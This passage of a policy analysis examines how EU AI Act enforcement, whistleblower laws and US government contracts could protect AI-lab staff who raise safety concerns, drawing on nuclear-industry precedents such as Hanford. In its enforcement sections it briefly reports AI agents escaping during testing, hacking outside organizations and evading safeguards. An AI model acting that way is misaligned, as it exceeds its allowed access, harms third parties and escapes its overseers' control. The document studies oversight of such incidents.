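The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security, is only for providers whose models pose systemic risk.

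Measure 8.3 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's examples of this include leaders who set the right tone, staff independent enough to assess risks without bias, and reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. Other examples are anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

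The code's examples of evidence for a healthy culture, which include staff surveys and reporting channels, are the closest match in AI regulation to the NRC's safety-conscious work environment. The NRC itself never required staff surveys in a general rule. The code doesn't make each example a separate duty, so a signatory that never surveys its staff could cite its reporting channel as evidence of a healthy culture. Since a company can choose which evidence to show, a regulator would learn most by asking for the items it left out.

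### How a voluntary code gains force

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter call the code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the Act. Under *Article 55*, a provider that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether those means are adequate.

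Refusing to sign the code doesn't free a company from the subjects it covers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. A company that hasn't signed may therefore have to explain what it does instead of Measure 8.3.

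By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. About six weeks before it fired Devin Kim, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the promises about staff. The signature probably gave Kim no claim of his own, since signatories make these promises to show regulators that they comply, not as terms of employment.

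The digital omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, limited the legal force the code can have. According to its recitals, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory has useful evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal legal act. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

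### Can the Commission punish a broken promise?

The Commission probably can't fine a provider just for breaking a commitment in the code of practice. It can fine providers for infringing the Act, but the code's commitments are not provisions of the Act. A signatory that fires someone for contacting the authorities might therefore break national law and its promise to the AI Office without facing a fine from the Commission. California is stricter here, since SB 53 penalizes large developers that break their own published frameworks.

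Breaking a commitment under the code could still hurt a company indirectly. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers keep to the code. A signatory that has abandoned part of it loses its easiest way of showing compliance, and would have to justify itself much as a non-signatory does. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine for a different violation, so a company that broke them will find it harder to argue for a lower fine than one that kept them.

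These consequences matter most when a company both ignores its staff and misses a risk. Suppose three researchers warned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and managers suppressed the warning. The Commission could treat that as evidence of poor risk assessment. It would have a much weaker case if the managers had fixed the model and then fired the researchers.

### The AI Office's powers

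The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does most of the investigating, while the Commission takes the formal decisions. Either step can start with a conversation with the developer, which the Act calls a structured dialogue, but the Commission can go further if the answers don't satisfy it.

The Commission can first request any documents and information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Under *Article 91*, as published online by the Commission, a request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission could ask for internal warnings about a model's risks, since they help show whether the provider assessed those risks properly. A question about general morale would be harder to justify.

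If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. *Article 92* allows the Commission to demand access to the model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, this can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators do.

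That power applies to the model. An evaluator with an employee's access can repeat a researcher's experiment and find out whether her warning was right, but that access doesn't show what happened to her after she gave it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement, but there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

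The Commission's power to recall a model is close to a power to suspend a license, although providers don't need a license. The Commission is much less able to use the threat of a recall to change how a company treats its staff. A recall over one dismissal would almost certainly be disproportionate, and a court would expect the Commission to tie the recall to a risk from the model.

Article 93 also has a rough equivalent of the NRC's confirmatory order. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. It can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks the commitment. A provider could offer an independent channel for safety warnings, arguing that it helps catch dangerous models before release, but the provider has to make the offer and somebody has to connect the channel to a systemic risk. Southern Nuclear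 accepted a review of dismissals because the NRC had already found retaliation. An AI provider facing questions about a model has less reason to volunteer such a review.

### Fines and the digital omnibus

*Article 101* of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €300 million, far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty.

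The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently when it did one of the following:

- broke a relevant provision of the Act
- ignored a request for information, or answered it incompletely or misleadingly
- failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

If the AI Office asks a company for internal warnings about a model and the company hides one, it risks a fine for the false answer even if the model turns out to be safe. A researcher who knows about the withheld warning would be well placed to report it.

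Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It normally has five years to act, but each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Providers have had to meet the model duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain hiring tools and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, but left the fines and the enforcement date for the model duties unchanged.

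It also gave the AI Office a new power that looks more like an NRC inspection. When a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can enter the company's premises, copy records and ask staff to explain them. But this power would be hard to use against retaliation. It applies only to premises in the EU, so a team in San Francisco would be out of reach. It is also meant for enforcing the rules on AI systems, not Article 55, and the questions must relate to the subject of the inspection.

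### What the Whistleblower Directive adds

Article 87 of the AI Act deals with retaliation in a single sentence, which applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*. This took effect on August 2, 2026. Until then, the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the Act, and confidentiality was their main safeguard, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

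A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and the resulting national laws bind employers. These laws protect more people than SB 53 does, covering contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. A worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she can report to an authority without telling her employer first. Companies with 50 or more workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and they must tell the worker within about three months what they have done about her report.

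The burden of proof also favors the worker. Once she shows she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove it had a different and justified reason for its action. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that the report contributed to the punishment.

The Directive also defines retaliation broadly, to include suspension, intimidation, harassment and threats of retaliation. A court applying that definition might well have counted the long paid leave in the TVA case as retaliation.

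Its main weakness is that it protects reports about breaches of law, including likely future ones, but not every report about danger. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous is protected only if she has reasonable grounds to believe her information concerns a breach. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent.

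National courts and authorities handle whistleblowers' employment claims. They can award compensation and, in many countries, temporary relief while the case runs. Each country sets its own penalties for employers. The Commission can investigate what a whistleblower reported about a model, but it can't decide her employment claim.

### One report from four cities

Suppose an AI company has safety researchers in Dublin, London, Zurich and San Francisco. One researcher in each city tells the AI Office that the company concealed a serious incident, and the company works out who they are and fires all four.

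All of them could use the AI Office's reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is open to people "professionally connected" to a provider, so people well beyond the EU can use it, but the legal protection mostly doesn't extend to them. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The Dublin researcher has the strongest case. Irish law implements the Directive, which treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority. She can sue her employer in Ireland, and the company will have to prove that it did not fire her for the report.

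In London, she would rely on Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, since the UK left the EU and never adopted the Directive. British law protects reports about breaches of legal obligations, including foreign ones. But it protects a worker more readily if she tells her employer or a body on an official list, and the AI Office doesn't appear to be on that list. To be protected when reporting to the AI Office, she would have to meet stricter conditions, such as having already told her employer and acting reasonably in making the report.

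The researcher in Zurich is probably worst off. Switzerland has no general whistleblower law for private companies, and its parliament rejected one in 2020. A court can find a dismissal abusive, but it can normally award no more than six months' pay and can't order her employer to take her back. Swiss criminal law also restricts giving business secrets to foreign authorities, so she could face prosecution for sending the wrong document. She should talk to a lawyer before she uses the tool.

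In San Francisco, the researcher can't rely on SB 53 alone, because the AI Office is not on its list of recipients. California's general whistleblower law covers only violations of local, state or federal law, so it doesn't cover violations of the AI Act. The researcher could argue that the concealment also broke SB 53, but a court would still have to accept that a report to a foreign regulator is protected. It would be safer to send the same information to California's attorney general as well.

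| City | Main source of protection | Does it cover a report to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | Irish law implementing the Directive | Yes |
| London | Employment Rights Act 1996 | Only under stricter conditions |
| Zurich | Swiss employment law | Doubtful, with a risk of prosecution |
| San Francisco | SB 53 and California's Labor Code | Probably not, unless she also reports to someone on California's list |

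These answers could change with the contract. An employee of an Irish subsidiary who works in Zurich for a few months might still be able to rely on Irish law.

Karl Koch, founder of an initiative that supports AI whistleblowers, has compared the European channel to US regulators, which also accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. The AI Office can still use a tip from abroad to investigate. But anonymity is the only protection the EU can offer many safety researchers at American companies, and it may not work if only five people knew about the incident.

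### Enforcement so far

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions. The Commission confirmed on September 1 that the requests had gone to more than thirty providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). One group of questions covered safety, and another covered copyright and transparency.

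Ten days later, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's escaped agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that providers needed to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The first cases involve the same kind of incidents that led California to sue OpenAI. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. One case was the July attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes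 the Euronews report, the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it considered what they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but did not mention the treatment of staff.

OpenAI also failed to file a formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it isn't entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Someone inside the company could help the AI Office by explaining what managers knew and when.

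No fine against a provider of general-purpose models seems to have become public, and there is no public sign that the Commission has asked a provider about retaliation.

### Does the Act cover models that companies are still testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the Hugging Face attack. The Act applies to providers that put models on the EU market, but the agents escaped during testing. A company could argue that it has no duties under the Act for a model it hasn't released.

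The Commission could reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to address risks that may stem from the "development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later releases. It is weaker for an experimental model that the company never releases, even if it already sells other models in Europe.

This dispute matters for whistleblowers because safety researchers often find problems before release, when there is still time to fix them. If the Act doesn't cover the model yet, their employer may argue that they reported no breach and so had no protection. They could answer that they had reasonable grounds to think the Act applied, which seems fair when lawyers disagree about it. But a cautious researcher may still wait until release, when people could already be using an unsafe model.

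### Other criticisms

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In the Commission's defense, those powers began only after the attack, and it sent its first requests within weeks. The whistleblower tool already existed, but an employee in the EU who used it in July to report the attack would not automatically have had the Directive's protection.

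Another worry is that the regulator has too few staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the companies it checks have far more researchers. The Commission can hire independent experts, and the omnibus requires it to give the AI Office "adequate resources", though that depends on the EU's budget. A small office should also value tips from insiders more, because insiders can tell it which of several thousand documents to read.

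*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access won't be enough because providers still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. It proposes a public taxonomy, a common list of such choices, so that companies have to disclose them. This could also help staff, because a researcher could more easily show that her employer had ignored a warning if the company had written down when it would stop testing and why. Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy, putting EU safety teams inside the companies. Employees could then talk to an official in the building, but companies outside the EU would have to let the officials in.

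Member states have also been slow. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervising AI, although the deadline was August 2025. The delay matters less for overseeing the largest developers, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models itself.

Delays in writing the Whistleblower Directive into national law are more serious. The deadline was December 2021, and in March 2025 the Court of Justice fined five member states for missing it, including Germany, which had to pay €34 million. The Commission took those countries to court, and all member states now have laws implementing the directive. But the Commission's 2024 review found gaps in how they had defined the scope of protection and the safeguards against retaliation.

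Those gaps could decide a case, because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private employer. If a national law lists the EU rules it covers and leaves out the AI Act, an employer could fire a worker and then argue that she has no protection. She could reply that Article 87 is part of a regulation and that the court should read national law to match it, and she might win.

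## Can government contracts enforce speak-up rules?

A government that buys from an AI developer can set contract terms for how the developer treats its staff. The US Energy Department has done something like this for decades at nuclear sites that don't need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It can fine a contractor, cut its pay or end its contract, but it has seldom used these powers against contractors that punish people for raising concerns.

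Federal law also protects many employees of AI companies that sell to the government, including some who warn about models the government hasn't bought. But the law only bans retaliation, so an agency that wanted working speak-up channels and a healthy climate would have to require them in the contract.

### How the Energy Department binds its contractors

Private companies and universities run the Energy Department's laboratories, weapons plants and cleanup sites, where the NRC generally has no authority. The department is both their customer and their main safety regulator. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, considers this arrangement unusual (*Department of Energy*, 2016).

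The Department of Energy's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (Code of Federal Regulations, Part 708, 2019) bans retaliation against contractors' staff who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger to workers or the public, or gross mismanagement. They can report to the department, Congress, their employer or a contractor higher up the chain. The rule expressly counts intimidation and threats as retaliation, so the narrow reading of punishment that saved TVA would probably be harder to defend here.

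An employee has 90 days to file a complaint. Once the case reaches the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, an investigator has 60 days to report and can enter the site, copy records and take sworn statements. A hearing should follow within 90 days and a decision about 60 days later. Dana waited two years for a judge, but on this timetable she would have an answer in seven or eight months. The judge could also send her back to work while her employer appealed. However, officials can extend every deadline, and the employer always learns who complained.

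Making the employer obey an order is harder. If it refuses, the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, may decline to reimburse some of its costs or may terminate the contract, but does not have to do either. In 1998 a whistleblower who had won $300,000 sued the department for failing to enforce its order. The judge dismissed the case but called the rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation". GAO notes that the department revised the rule a year later without closing this gap.

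Fines follow a separate procedure, set out in Part 820 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993). The department can fine only contractors it indemnifies (those whose liability for a nuclear accident it has agreed to cover) and their suppliers. In effect, a contractor accepts the risk of fines in exchange for the indemnity, much as a reactor owner accepts it along with a license. The maximum fine is $262,614 per violation per day, about 70% of the NRC's maximum.

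The retaliation must concern nuclear safety, and the department's enforcement director cannot act until 180 days after the alleged retaliation. If the worker files a complaint or sues, the director must suspend any action until 60 days after a final decision. The delay keeps two bodies from reaching opposite conclusions about the same firing, but the worker's colleagues may not see a penalty for years.

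Control over fees is the stronger power. The department's standard clause for companies that manage its sites, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), lets the contracting officer cut a contractor's fee for a safety failure without going to court. The cut is 26% to 100% for the most serious failures, 11% to 26% for significant ones and up to 11% for the rest. A contractor due $50 million for the year would lose between $5.5 million and $13 million for a significant failure, before any reduction for mitigating factors. The lower figure is about 20 times the maximum fine for one day.

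The clause does not list retaliation as a failure, but it does list breaking the contractor's approved safety management system, and department policy treats a workplace free of retaliation as part of safety management. A contracting officer could probably penalize retaliation on that basis. The contractor would have a fair complaint, though, if nobody had told it how to judge whether employees are too afraid to speak up.

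### The Hanford waste plant

The Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, to treat radioactive waste left over from producing material for nuclear weapons there. Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager at the subcontractor URS, worked on the project. At a meeting on July 1, 2010, he questioned whether the plant's vessels would mix the waste adequately, and he was off the project the next day.

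He had also questioned whether Bechtel had met a contract milestone that earned it a multimillion-dollar bonus, according to EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011). If so, the department's own bonus had given managers a reason to want the question closed, an example of how fees can reward silence as well as punish it.

Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department but can't give it orders. The board left his retaliation claim to others and investigated the workplace, interviewing 45 witnesses and examining more than 30,000 pages. Its *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) describes a "chilled atmosphere" on the project. By then Tamosaitis was in a basement cubicle with no meaningful work, which many colleagues took as a constant reminder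 of what happens to people who raise expensive problems. One safety expert testified that staff avoided the department's employee concerns program because they thought it would "bury issues".

Department officials were part of the problem. In October 2010, an expert witness at the board's public hearing declined to defend a figure the department used to estimate how quickly radioactive particles settle out of the air. The figure was more than three times too high, which made an accident look less dangerous to people nearby. Senior officials rebuked the witness at a meeting afterward. An agency that wants its plant finished on time shares some of its contractor's reasons to dislike bad news.

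The board asked the Energy Secretary to take charge of repairing the safety culture, to check whether other sites had the same weaknesses, and to review how managers had treated Tamosaitis. It closed the matter eight years later, in July 2019, satisfied that the department had dealt with the underlying causes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019).

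Tamosaitis also pursued his own claim under the nuclear whistleblower statute, which lets an employee go to federal court after a year of agency inaction. The appeals court's opinion, *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (Berzon, 2014), gave Tamosaitis the right to a jury. His claim against the Energy Department failed because he had not first pursued it through the agency process for a year, according to Justia's *Tomosaitis v. URS Inc* (2014). The court rejected URS's defense that it had only followed its customer's wishes, and Pillsbury warned other employers that acting at a customer's direction would not protect them either.

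In August 2015 he settled for $4.1 million, and the contractor admitted nothing. No court or agency ruled that anyone had retaliated against him, and the department normally wants such a ruling before it considers a fine.

### Why the department rarely punished anyone

GAO reported in 2016 that the Department of Energy had cited contractors for retaliation only twice in 20 years, in 2005 and 2008, and had sent one warning letter, in 2004. In 2013 the department decided that it had no authority to punish retaliation over nuclear safety, because it had announced its ban on such retaliation in a policy statement and never adopted it as a rule. Officials did not explain to GAO why the policy statement had been sufficient for the 2005 and 2008 citations.

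Contracting officers did little about staff who were afraid to raise concerns. One told the auditors that the department manages the contractor, not the contractor's employees. At the same site, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with the department's concerns program, then warned staff at a meeting not to take concerns to the program. Complaints from its employees then dropped sharply. At another site, a prime contractor received a letter confirming a subcontractor's safety concern, and the subcontractor lost its contract the next day.

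The department also failed to enforce the terms that gave it access to evidence. In 2014 the Energy Secretary's office asked the department's inspector general to review the firing of Donna Busche, another Hanford employee. Two contractors withheld several thousand emails and other documents, mostly by claiming legal privilege, although their contracts required them to produce even privileged documents. The inspector general could not reach a conclusion about the firing.

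The department's inspector general found that the department had reimbursed three whistleblower settlements, totaling more than $1.8 million, without evidence of a proper review.

GAO partly blamed the lack of guidance on what counts as evidence of a chilled workplace and what to do about one. That is surely part of the explanation, but the department also needed its contractors to finish the work, and an official who cuts a company's fee still has to work with that company afterward.

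The rules have improved since then. The department made retaliation over nuclear safety a punishable violation in January 2017, and it now checks Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter for cases to pursue, according to GAO's record of its recommendations. It also revised its safety policy in 2018, though only in broad terms. The department now has fewer excuses for inaction, but these changes don't show whether it punishes contractors more often.

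### What federal contracts already require of AI suppliers

The Pentagon is a large customer for AI. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, and in May 2026 it agreed with eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

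Two federal statutes protect the employees of federal contractors. Section 4712 of Title 41 (U.S. Code, *Public Contracts*) is the general law. Section 4701 of Title 10 (U.S. Code, *Contractor employees*, 2023) covers contractors of the Defense Department and NASA. Both include subcontractors, so they may apply to a developer that sells its model through another company.

Standard contract clauses repeat these protections. Civilian agencies use clause 52.203-17 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, and the Defense Department uses clause 252.203-7002 of its own supplement. Both require suppliers to inform their staff of their rights in writing. Another clause, 52.203-19, bars suppliers from using confidentiality agreements to keep staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators.

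The Trump administration has been rewriting the Regulation since 2025, so the wording and numbering may change. The rewrite can't remove the underlying right, because Congress applied section 4712 directly to all new contracts from July 2013.

Suppose Dana's employer sells a model to the Defense Department and fires her for reporting a skipped test. She has three years to complain to the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, doesn't allege anything the statute bans, or repeats a case she has already brought elsewhere. The investigation can take up to 180 days, or up to 360 if she agrees, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide.

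The agency head can order the company to reinstate the employee, pay damages and cover her legal costs. If the company refuses, the agency must take it to court, and she can join the case. If the agency rejects her complaint, or has issued no order after 210 days, she can start afresh in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53.

An employee can't sign these rights away, but a federal appeals court held in 2020 that an employer can enforce an agreement to send such disputes to private arbitration, where her colleagues might never hear the result. Neither statute provides for a fine, so the company's cost depends on how much one employee lost and whether she pursues a claim.

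### Would a warning about an unreleased model count?

The two statutes probably protect reports of a danger unrelated to the contract, if the danger is concrete enough. Most of the disclosures they protect concern the contract, such as gross mismanagement of it or lawbreaking related to it. But both also protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which needn't involve what the government bought. The defense statute makes this clearer by putting such dangers in a separate paragraph. A researcher who believes that an unreleased model could help someone build a biological weapon might therefore have a claim even if the Pentagon uses a different model.

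Her employer could reasonably argue that a law about contractors shouldn't govern a private research project, or that a danger isn't specific while the model is still on the company's own servers. When federal employees rely on the same phrase, courts ask how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how bad it would be. A failed weapons test on a model due out next week would probably qualify, but a general worry that a training method will cause trouble in later models probably would not.

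Whether section 4701 applies could also depend on the form of the deal. The Pentagon made its 2025 agreement with OpenAI Public Sector, a subsidiary that may not employ a given OpenAI researcher. The agreement was also an "other transaction", a flexible kind of agreement that falls outside most purchasing rules, so a court might have to decide whether it counts as a contract under section 4701.

The employee also has to tell the right person.

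| Whom she tells | Does the disclosure count? |
|---|---|
| A manager or colleague whose job includes dealing with misconduct | Yes |
| A member of Congress, an inspector general or GAO | Yes |
| The federal official who oversees the contract | Yes |
| A state attorney general | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| A federal tester who examines models before release | Doubtful, unless the tester also oversees the contract |
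| An outside testing organization or a journalist | No |

The protection largely excludes intelligence work. Employees of a supplier to an intelligence agency have no claim if what they disclose relates to the agency's activities or was discovered while working on that contract. An engineer who adapts a model for the National Security Agency could therefore have more alarming information than other suppliers' employees but less protection for disclosing it.

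### False claims and debarment

The False Claims Act carries heavier penalties. A company that lies to get paid under a federal contract can owe three times what the government lost, plus penalties. An employee who exposes the lie can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of any money recovered.

The False Claims Act could apply to a speak-up promise if the company falsely certified that it was keeping the promise and the promise mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that if an agency knowingly pays despite a violation, that is strong evidence that the broken term didn't matter. So lax enforcement like the Energy Department's can weaken a term in court as well. If the model the government bought worked well, it would also be hard to say what the government had lost.

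An agency can also suspend or debar a company, which bars it from new contracts across the federal government. A suspension lasts while an investigation or court case runs, and a debarment usually lasts up to three years. The listed grounds include serious breaches of contract and a catch-all for conduct that makes a company unfit for public business, but they don't specifically include retaliation. A supplier that repeatedly defied orders to reinstate people might qualify. A single firing almost never would, because debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish the company.

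Debarment is probably most useful as a threat. A company facing debarment can often sign an administrative agreement instead, in which it might accept an outside monitor and report to the agency for several years. Such an agreement would work much like an NRC confirmatory order.

### A speak-up condition in plain words

None of these laws makes a supplier answer its employees' concerns or find out whether they are afraid. A contract condition could do both. Based on the NRC's orders and on what went wrong at the Energy Department, it might read:

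1. The supplier will not punish anyone who works on its models, including outside contractors, for honestly raising a safety concern. This applies whether or not the concern proves correct and whether or not the government buys the model.
2. Staff may take a concern to a manager, to a named person outside their own team, or to the agency's inspector general. No employment contract or settlement may prevent this.
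3. The supplier will answer every concern in writing within 30 days.
4. Before the supplier suspends or dismisses anyone who raised a concern in the past two years, someone outside that person's chain of command will review the decision and record the reasons.
5. Each year, outsiders acceptable to the agency will ask staff whether they feel free to speak up, and will send the results to the agency.
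6. The supplier will give the inspector general the records needed to investigate a complaint, and will list any document it withholds as privileged.
7. The agency will hold back 10% of each payment until the end of the year. It may keep some or all of that money if the inspector general finds a breach.
8. The supplier will not charge the government for the cost of settling or losing a retaliation case.
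9. These duties last until two years after the final payment. The agency may not use them to change the supplier's limits on how customers use its models.

The holdback replaces the fee cuts that the Energy Department can make, since many AI suppliers charge a fixed price and have no separate fee to cut. If an agency spent the full $200 million on one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, it would hold back $20 million, more than 50 times the NRC's maximum fine for one violation on one day. The inspector general decides whether there was a breach, rather than the contracting officer, who is responsible for getting the product delivered.

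Getting this condition into contracts would be harder than writing it. When agencies buy commercial products, they are supposed to use mostly terms that a law requires or that are customary in the market. President Obama tried a related requirement in 2014, when he ordered bidders for large contracts to disclose their labor law violations. A court blocked most of the resulting rule in October 2016. Congress struck it down in March 2017, using a procedure that stops agencies from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. A narrower condition about safety warnings might survive, but it would be more likely to if a statute required it.

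### The October 2026 Senate bill and state purchasing

One bill in Congress could carry such a condition. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It covers companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Defense Department, which would have 180 days to write reporting rules for them. According to Vincent, suppliers would have to:

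- disclose their security practices, who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery
- report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that the issue is material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

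These duties could help a researcher who finds a model evading its safeguards. If her employer hid the problem, the company would break a rule related to a defense contract, and section 4701 protects her for reporting that breach even if the danger itself is too vague to qualify for protection. A false certification might also expose the company to a suit under the False Claims Act.

But none of the duties Vincent describes protects the people likely to notice the problem. Banks says the bill will help the Pentagon "stop insider threats", and a company under pressure to find such threats might first suspect its most persistent internal critic. The senators could reduce this risk by adding the condition's ban on retaliation to the bill.

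States also buy AI. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop certifications for AI vendors on matters such as illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights. The order did not cover how vendors treat employees who raise safety concerns, and no state seems to have made that a condition of buying AI.

A state purchasing condition could survive even if Congress overrides laws like SB 53. When President Trump called for federal legislation to override state AI laws in December 2025, he proposed exempting states' own purchasing. But states can't use purchasing to regulate whatever they like. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that denied state business to companies that repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the state was trying to punish them. Requiring a vendor to promise how it will treat staff during the contract would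 be easier to defend than barring it for past violations.

### Would it reach only suppliers?

A contract condition binds only companies that sign the contract. A developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore it, and so could one that thinks the business isn't worth the trouble.

This matters less because many of the largest American developers want government customers. The Pentagon's agreements in May included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But they did not include Anthropic, so a condition in those agreements would have left out one of the leading developers. Staff would also lose their protection once a supplier stopped contracting with the government and the two-year period ran out. A contract condition could therefore supplement a law that covers every large developer, but it would be a poor replacement for one.

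### Can the government afford to walk away?

The Energy Department kept Bechtel at Hanford despite the board's findings, and replacing the builder of a half-finished nuclear plant would have been slow and expensive. Agencies that build their work around one AI model could have similar trouble replacing its developer.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a useful test. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. In October the relationship was still "sharply fractured", according to Vincent.

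The government can stop buying from a leading developer, but in Anthropic's case Trump allowed up to six months to phase out the company's products, and several competitors were ready to take the business. Switching would be much harder if only one company had the model an agency needed, or if several suppliers broke the same condition at once. Officials were also defending something they wanted for themselves, and they may be less willing to give up a useful model because its maker mistreated a researcher.

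Smaller sanctions avoid some of this difficulty. An agency that can't do without a model can still withhold, say, 10% of the payment, and the company has little reason to stop supplying a customer that pays the rest.

### Could officials use the power for other ends?

The Anthropic dispute is better evidence for this objection. The Pentagon used its buying power to push Anthropic to drop limits that the company considered safety measures. An official could use a speak-up condition in much the same way. If a supplier refused some military use, the agency could use concerns about how it treats staff as a pretext for withholding money, while ignoring real retaliation at a more cooperative company. Item 9 of the condition forbids this, but an official's motive is hard to prove.

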